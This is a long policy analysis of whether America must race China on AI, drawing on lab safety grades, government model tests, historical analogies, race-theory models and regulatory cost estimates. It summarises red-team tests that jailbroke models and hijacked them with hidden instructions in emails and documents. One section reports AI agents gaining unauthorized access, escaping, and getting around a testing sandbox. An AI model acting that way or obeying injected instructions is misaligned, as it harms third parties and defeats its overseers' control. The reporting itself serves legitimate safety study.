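| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
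| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, about one letter grade lower. That supports the first half of premise 1. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the national averages, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, so concern about careless developers should extend to American ones.

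The gap is widest in risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies failed. It is narrower in current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents. No company in any country scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

These marks depend heavily on what companies disclose. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, and a company that deals with its regulator in private will look worse than one that publishes everything. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. (Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, had published one in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI.)

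Published frameworks can also make American companies look safer than they are. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of their safety policies now include a version of the race argument, making a pause depend on what competitors do.

Chinese practice has changed since the institute collected its evidence. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several steps from the autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek had outsiders test its V4 Pro system for the risk of loss of control, Moonshot made its Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Thorbecke doubts that these steps will be enough, and a few weeks of better conduct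 is a short record, but the 3.6% figure is already a little out of date as a description of China today.

Chinese institutes also run their own tests on models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which a government-affiliated institute found high risks in Chinese models. One round, in July 2025, covered 15 models from three companies. The institute left most of the names out of its results, so customers can't use the results to avoid the worst models.

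### American tests of Chinese models

Government testers can check what companies don't publish. Leading Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable such model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI tested it on its own servers.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated bad purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI then tried to hijack it by hiding hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working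 with. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model took longer to work on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, but not as long as on closed American ones.

The comparison is slightly uneven because CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters used in their public versions, but tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone running them at home would find them. Z.ai's own online service might refuse more requests, so the test may understate how careful Z.ai is with its customers. This matters less for the danger to everyone else, because a criminal can download the model and remove even its built-in refusals.

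In July the American testers joined Britain's AI Security Institute to examine Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers also measured its skill at attacks, with the American models' extra filters switched off for comparison. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models achieved 20 on average.

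The Chinese models had weaker safeguards, but their dangerous abilities were also weaker. This narrows the safety gap only temporarily. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

Chinese models seem to be getting harder to abuse. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that in 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks. Together with the GLM-5.2 test, this shows that a leading Chinese model need not be as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's were, though not that any one developer has improved, since GLM-5.2 comes from a different company.

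### The view from Beijing

Chinese commentators describe America as the reckless one. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that the wish to contain China is pushing safety aside in American policy. Chen points to Anthropic's admission that its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in four incidents during tests. OpenAI's agents also escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But the problem is not only American. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British testing sandbox in August.

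Beijing also treats American models as a threat. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Global Times is no more neutral than an American lobbyist, but much of what it cites is accurate. For example, it can quote Trump on winning and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety and that losing the edge to China would threaten national security.

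China's plans give some support to its claim that it is not racing for AGI. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The current Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a crash programme would need. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

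However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and a government with a secret programme would not describe it in a published plan. The evidence makes an all-out Chinese race unlikely but does not rule it out.

An official in Beijing can use American speeches and accidents to support premise 1, just as Guthrie and Cruz use Chinese ones. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people arguing for guardrails in China. American safety advocates face the same kind of objection, based on China's ambitions.

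### Rivals that governments misjudged

Governments have been wrong about their rivals before. Scientists in America had good reason to begin warning of a German atomic bomb in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Fear of a German bomb started the American project. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists continued with little more than a small reactor programme. Allied investigators learned this from papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project because his reason for joining was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work did not slow down.

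In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had led analysts to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, far fewer than America had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force and overtook the American total around 1970. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction to Kennedy's.

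The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical case for suspecting a rival. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

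The Soviet biological weapons program was worse than most people feared, and American restraint had not made the Soviets careful. Yet Ken Alibek, who helped run the program, known as Biopreparat, had also misjudged his rival. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

Satellites corrected the missile estimates within about a year. The germ weapons treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could break it for nearly two decades without anyone proving it. A rival's AI is harder to check than its missiles but easier than its germ weapons. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 within weeks because Z.ai had put it on the internet, but it cannot test a system that a Chinese laboratory keeps to itself. Chinese testers have the same difficulty with unreleased American models.

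### How belief in a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI as a race when it may not be one. They argued that the description can do harm by itself because it discourages countries from working together on safety and may persuade others that they have to race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling, according to Transformer.

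Suppose Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing to build AGI, so it drops safety rules and cuts off China's supply of advanced chips. Beijing had mainly wanted to use AI in factories and services, but it now faces a rival that openly seeks dominance, so it puts more money into chips and frontier models. Washington takes the spending as proof that it was right all along. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that something like this has already happened, citing Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Supporters of chip controls can reply that China set out to make its own chips long before America restricted sales in 2022. The controls probably made that existing effort more urgent.

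Racing also prevents a country from getting evidence that might have corrected the mistake. Suppose America thinks there is a 50% chance that China will race whatever America does, and a 50% chance that China will race only if America does. If America races first, China will race in both cases, so America won't learn which kind of rival it faces. It can find out only by holding back, but then it loses time if China races anyway.

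Defenders of the matching argument can grant all this and still say that a prudent government plans for the worst case. Washington can't see inside Chinese laboratories, and the Soviet Union hid a programme with tens of thousands of employees. On this view, it is better to waste some money and take some extra risk by being too suspicious, because a government that is too trusting may lose to a dictatorship for good.

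In the worked example, whether this reply succeeds depends on how bad it is to lose the race. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 200 points. If losing the race is harmless, a state that is careful against a careless rival ends up 6 points worse off than if it had been careless too, while a state that is careless against a careful rival gives up 31.5 points. Misplaced suspicion is then the worse mistake, so the prudent choice is to be careful. But if losing the race means a loss of 100 points, misplaced trust loses the state 27 points and misplaced suspicion only 3. The prudent choice is then to be careless, and the state should be careful only if it is at least 90% confident that its rival will be.

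That calculation treats the rival's conduct as fixed. Suppose instead that the rival can see what we do, and that a rival who would have been careful becomes careless if we are. If we wrongly suspect such a rival and skip safety, both sides end up careless, and we lose 50 points instead of 3. To justify being careful, we now need to be only about 35% confident, rather than 90%, that the rival will be careful if we are. A planner who considers only the danger of trusting China too much overlooks the worst outcome that America could cause by itself.

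Nobody knows whether China would take more care if the United States did. Thorbecke attributes China's safety measures this autumn partly to pressure at home and partly to the debate abroad about existential risk. If that is right, Chinese developers pay attention to what Americans say about safety, and their conduct is not settled, contrary to premise 1.

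## Whether one side's restraint lowers the danger

Premise 2 of the matching argument is that our own restraint would not make the world much safer. Restraint could help by removing the danger our own systems would have added, and by changing what the rival does. The worked example of two states covered only the first, direct effect. Economists and political scientists have modelled both effects, and their answers differ widely, mainly because they make different assumptions about where a disaster would come from.

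### Whose carelessness counts

The best formal case for premise 2 is a model by the economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In it, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful against rivals, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. The danger therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If the first atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, for example, German restraint would not have protected anyone from an American test.

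A player who is more careful than its rival can then loosen its restrictions to the rival's level, which improves its chance of winning and adds no danger. So all players end up equally careful, and the one who values victory most determines which levels of restraint can last. If even a small advantage in power is almost certain to decide the contest, the only stable outcome is no restraint. This holds even if every player values victory at a tiny fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

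That is very close to the matching argument, but Polborn's model also allows for restraint. When the contest is less decisive, careful levels can be stable too, because a player who exceeds them raises the risk to itself. Polborn adds that if the players choose one after another, only the best of the stable outcomes remains. A side that visibly goes first can therefore lead its rival to choose a careful level, even though its own care has no direct effect.

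In the worked example, much depends on the source of the danger. A careful system causes a disaster 5% of the time and a careless one 30%.

| What can cause a disaster | Both careless | One careful | Both careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's system | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| Only the more careless system | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Either system, independently | 51% | 33.5% | 9.75% |

Premise 2 is strictly true only in the middle row. If either system can cause a disaster on its own, one side's care lowers the risk by 17.5 percentage points, more than two fifths of the reduction both sides could achieve together.

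Different AI dangers belong in different rows. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model that will answer, so refusals by the others achieve little. Loss of control is closer to the bottom row, because every laboratory that trains a very powerful system runs its own risk of losing control of it. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for safeguards against misuse than for precautions against a developer's own system escaping.

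### Hostility, knowledge and the size of a lead

In the oldest of these models, the danger depends only on the winner's precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a random capability and lets it choose a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

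Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. There are *n* teams, and capability ranges from 0 to *μ*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

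or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* = 2, five bitter enemies (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If their enmity were half as strong, the risk would be 20%. Two bitter enemies would take no risk at all.

More information makes the race more dangerous. If the two bitter enemies each learn their own team's capability, the risk rises from zero to 33%, because a team that knows it is weak gambles. If they also learn each other's, the risk rises to 42%, because the leader skimps on safety whenever the other team is close behind.

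In the model, restraint can also backfire. When capabilities are public, a leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and the lead is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team has nothing to gain by overtaking it, and the risk is 50%. If the leader tries for 0.7, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and the risk rises to more than 80%. Here too, a leader should choose no more safety than its lead allows. With half as much enmity, the same lead would allow complete safety.

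In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and the result about public knowledge often reverses. When two states can see each other's capabilities, both compete less if they are far apart and both cut corners if they are close. If a small advantage nearly settles the race, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, and secrecy, where each state knows only its own position, is safer. When luck matters more, openness is safer. In one of the paper's examples, the switch comes where giving up a tenth of its possible precautions raises a state's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 65%.

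They illustrate the argument with the space race and South Africa's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly built its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990, and set off no such race. Two cases cannot prove much, especially since South Africa had no neighbour able to compete. Their account of the Manhattan Project is more useful. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. The work became secret and hurried as the goal grew clearer. If AI follows the same pattern, restraint will be easiest to agree on while nobody is sure what winning requires.

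According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *International Races for Risky Technologies* found that a wider gap between the leading and trailing states raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A natural explanation is that a laggard who cannot accept losing will take more risks, since being careful would guarantee defeat, while one who can accept second place will stop trying to catch up. So a long American lead would lead China to ease off only if Beijing thought it could accept an American victory.

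### One laboratory's restraint against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by a single laboratory with a common rule, a safety requirement that binds all competitors at once. It models three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The model runs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. A laboratory that arrives there earlier has a better chance at a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

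When the laboratories race, they take 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability is about 6%. The probability falls to 4.1% if all three must also spend a quarter of their computing power on safety research.

The gap comes from how each weighs one more month of delay. Delay postpones profits, and Gan sets the cost of waiting at 0.25% a month. Under a common rule, another month is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added together) by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory's own delay lowers the total hazard only a third as much as a delay by all three would, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075 to the threshold. The racing laboratory therefore requires about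 33 times as much safety from each month of delay.

Several of these figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose numbers are judgments about one scenario. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to make this their best choice. Other assumptions are that computing power doubles every six months and that safety knowledge builds up with time. This last assumption matters most. If a month of delay taught nobody anything about safety, it would only prolong the exposure to danger, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

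If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still helps, but it lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule is also drastic, since it cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. If it could delay arrival by no more than a year, it would lower the risk from 75% to only 47%.

If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop of 18 percentage points is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, so Gan concludes that restraint by one laboratory does much less than a rule for all. But the drop is not negligible, and most of it comes from the restrained laboratory itself. If its rivals had not reacted, Gan's formula would still put the risk at about 61%.

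Restraint cuts the laboratory's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. In the model, a voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

An American law would fall between these two cases, since it would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones. Gan does not model foreign rivals, but the same formula gives a rough estimate. If two of the three laboratories kept to the slow pace and the third continued at full speed, the risk would fall from 75% to about 40%. The third would also have less reason to hurry, because no rival would be close behind. Under Polborn's assumption, however, the risk would not fall unless the third laboratory slowed down too. Anyone who opposes a domestic rule because China would ignore it is relying on something like Polborn's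 assumption, and should explain why it fits the danger the rule addresses.

### Why companies may want rules for themselves

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce its model.

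A purely self-interested company can hold this view. In Gan's baseline, each of three laboratories has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, whether they all race or all obey a common rule. The chance that anyone survives to collect it is 25% if they race and 94% under the rule. Even after Gan allows for a wait more than four years longer, the rule more than triples each laboratory's expected payoff.

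Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more of the industry's resources go into speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. Dziuda gives the same explanation that Tan gives for states, which is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part (UChicago Harris, 2026).

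Such firms have a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone, since those rules could leave them better off. That answers Donald Trump's question about when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. JD Vance's suspicion that large companies use regulation to keep out smaller ones could still be right. In this model, having fewer firms can itself reduce the risk, so a rule that shut out newcomers might make the public safer and the incumbents more profitable. Limiting each firm's resources would reduce the danger only when the number of firms is above the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources lower the danger because firms spend part of them on safety.

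### When restraint makes a rival slow down

In the same model, when a firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states also respond to their rivals, so racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

But rivals do not always slow down. In Gan's model, their response depends on how much they still gain from haste. A laboratory gains most when its chance of winning is close to 50%. If one of two competitors holds back, the other becomes the favourite, gains less from haste and slows down. If one of five holds back, each of the others moves from a 20% chance toward 25%, which is closer to 50%, so they gain more from haste. A large prize counteracts this incentive to speed up, because a laboratory with a better chance of winning it also has more to lose in a catastrophe.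 Gan finds that a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize, divided by what a laboratory would keep without winning it, exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of laboratories. That threshold is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 15 for five.

With two competitors, the condition always holds. This is encouraging for a contest between America and China if it resembles a commercial one. Tan doubts that it does, because the first state to reach AGI would gain military and political dominance over the other, not just a larger market share.

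The models also differ on whether two competitors are more dangerous than several. In Polborn's model, two is usually the most dangerous number, because with more players a slight loosening of safety standards is less likely to decide who wins, while the danger still depends only on the player with the loosest standards. In Gan's model, the risk rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. With more laboratories, each has more competitors to take the prize from, and its own haste makes up a smaller part of the total danger, so it has less reason to hold back.

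A rival's haste can even be a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. If one firm releases early, the public discovers whether its system is safe. When the two systems are similar and private testing is unreliable, the other firm can learn a lot by waiting to see what happens. When testing is reliable and the first firm to market keeps a large advantage, both may rush. Sometimes they rush only because each fears losing that advantage, and each would wait if it expected the other to wait.

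This reason for waiting applies to mistakes that a company can undo. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and so prevent further harm. That assumption fits an unreliable medical chatbot much better than an open-weight model that people have already copied, or a system that has escaped its developer's control.

### Stopping without seeing the rival

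In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's restraint does nothing directly to lower the danger once its rival has pulled ahead. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. The danger depends on the more advanced technology, so it continues until both have stopped. A disaster destroys all of both firms' profits. A firm that stops alone keeps earning from what it has built, but falls further behind the one that continues.

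If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race still ends. Eventually, another step would add proportionally less to a firm's profits than to its chance of losing them all, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too, so neither goes further. Competition can still lead both firms past the point where a firm without rivals would have stopped, but not without limit.

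The case for restraint is weaker when a rival is slow to notice it. A firm that stops is exposed until its rival finds out, because the rival keeps advancing and creating danger in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. If detection is fast, both firms eventually stop, but they go too far first because each would rather stop second. This overshoot shrinks as detection gets faster.

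Distrust does more damage. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all. The danger is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster in each period if the firms carry on. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive, the two can still stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Waiting is then safe enough that neither firm will stop without proof, but the news is still too slow for either to risk stopping first. A firm benefits from stopping first only if the news takes less than 0.56 periods.

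Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it makes them better, but only where trust is very low. In this example, if each firm thought the other was more than about 12% likely to be willing to stop, disaster would not be certain at any speed of detection. The example assumes that stopping is permanent. A laboratory that could quietly start again would be harder to trust, though it would also risk less by stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may apply to America and China, but they leave restarting to later work.

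### How people behave in a race

All these models describe players who calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize.

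Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback that could wipe out everything the winner had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a participant's risk was that maximum times the share of rounds they had played unsafe. For example, someone in the 60% group who played unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. Neither prediction held, and unsafe play was common even at 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later.

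The clearest of the other patterns was that people copied their opponents. When a participant had just played safe and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with roughly 1.9 times the odds that the participant would play unsafe in the next round. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later. People who were behind took more risks than people who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe, the effect of position was just statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113).

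The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. They are also only associations. Each pair of players influenced each other throughout the nine rounds, so the data cannot show how much any single move caused the next. Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment also does not show how people would have behaved without competition.

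For states and companies, the most useful finding is that participants responded to an opponent's unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own, even though the opponent's moves threatened only their chance of winning. An unsafe move could cause a disaster only for the player who made it. The experiment therefore tests the competitive half of the matching argument and leaves out the shared danger that might hold a government back. Participants also had no board, voters or intelligence service, and they did not have months to think.

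Participants were also more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated the same game with simple strategies competing over many rounds of imitation, the best strategy at the 90% risk was to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. At the 60% risk, starting unsafe and then copying worked better.

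## How much speed safety measures cost

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, a round of safe development moved a player only two thirds as far as an unsafe one. If real safety measures slowed developers that much, premise 3, that such measures slow us down enough to matter, would be easy to defend. David Sacks implied a heavy burden when he said that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. To apply the inequality *T* × *V* > *B*, we need to know how many months each measure takes, which depends on how the measure works.

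| Safety measure | How it costs time |
|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Lawyers and engineers write documents |
| Tests alongside development | Testers use staff and computing power while training continues |
| Tests that delay release | A finished model waits |
| Computing power for safety research | Capability research gets fewer chips |
| Rules on users of AI | Businesses, schools and hospitals adopt AI later or not at all |
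| Limits on the pace of development | The developer deliberately trains later, or with less |

American state laws on the most advanced models mostly require disclosure and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as McGuireWoods explains in *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

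New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also gives a new state office the power to write more rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But a company that already publishes the required information in a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, does not have to write a separate transparency report.

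### Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of these laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at two non-profits that already test models for dangerous abilities, and put their annual budgets at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work itself. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the testing would add at most a thousandth to the training cost.

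People who worked at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he thought safety advocates would ask for next. If America could train a model ten times the size of China's best before these laws, it could train one about 9.8 times the size afterwards.

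The estimate depends most on the cost of the training run. If GPT-6 had cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same tests would have added 1%, and the tenfold allowance would have raised that to 10%. But AI companies do spend enough for Alexander's argument to hold. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. That money pays for serving customers as well as for training, but $250 million of safety work, ten times Alexander's direct cost, would be 0.25% of it.

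### Other forecasts

Most estimates of what these laws cost predate the duties themselves, so they are forecasts. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who opposed the RAISE Act, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers, reported in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $148 an hour, a typical rate for a cybersecurity consultant, the highest figure comes to about $416,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. The bill was also stricter then and still required outside audits.

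In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) suspects that official forecasts of compliance time are too low. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced models, which officials expected to take each company about 333 hours a year. Trade associations objected, and an estimate from Anthropic's model Claude was 1,140 hours for the first year. Even that is little more than half a year's work for one person. Government auditors who reviewed 200 such forecasts found large errors in both directions, including one that overstated the burden by more than 12 million hours.

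Since August 2025, the European Union has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Skadden, 2025). The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft then under negotiation. Compliance would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or 0.07% of the total investment. For a model trained with a hundredth of that computing power, the cost would fall only to about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of a much smaller investment. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate low, but it assumed San Francisco salaries and a repeated outside evaluation, which both raise the estimate.

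These percentages show why a burden that is negligible for a very large company can matter to a small one. Anthropic supports transparency rules but wants them to apply only to the largest developers.

Expressing the cost of safety measures as a share of investment also leaves out the time they take. The Future Society calculates that a five-person team would need three months to evaluate the smaller model and more than five months to evaluate the larger one. If the team works while training continues, the developer loses almost no time. If release must wait until the team has finished, the evaluation delays the larger model by more than five months, even though it costs only 0.07% of the investment.

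### From percentages to days

Suppose a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. A measure that adds a fraction *c* to the cost of training delays the moment when the developer can afford a model of any given size by

ln(1 + *c*) / ln(2.5) years.

An added cost of 2% delays the developer by 0.0216 years, or about 8 days. If the developer instead gives up a fraction *f* of its computing power, the delay is −ln(1 − *f*) / ln(2.5) years.

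ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* converts computing power into time in another way. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Losing computing power delays developers less by this measure, presumably because they also progress each month through better methods.

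| Loss | Delay if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs 2% more | 8 days | 3 days |
| Training costs 10% more | 38 days | 14 days |
| A tenth of computing power goes to safety research | 42 days | 15 days |
| A quarter goes to safety research | 115 days | 41 days |
| Half goes to safety research | 276 days | 99 days |

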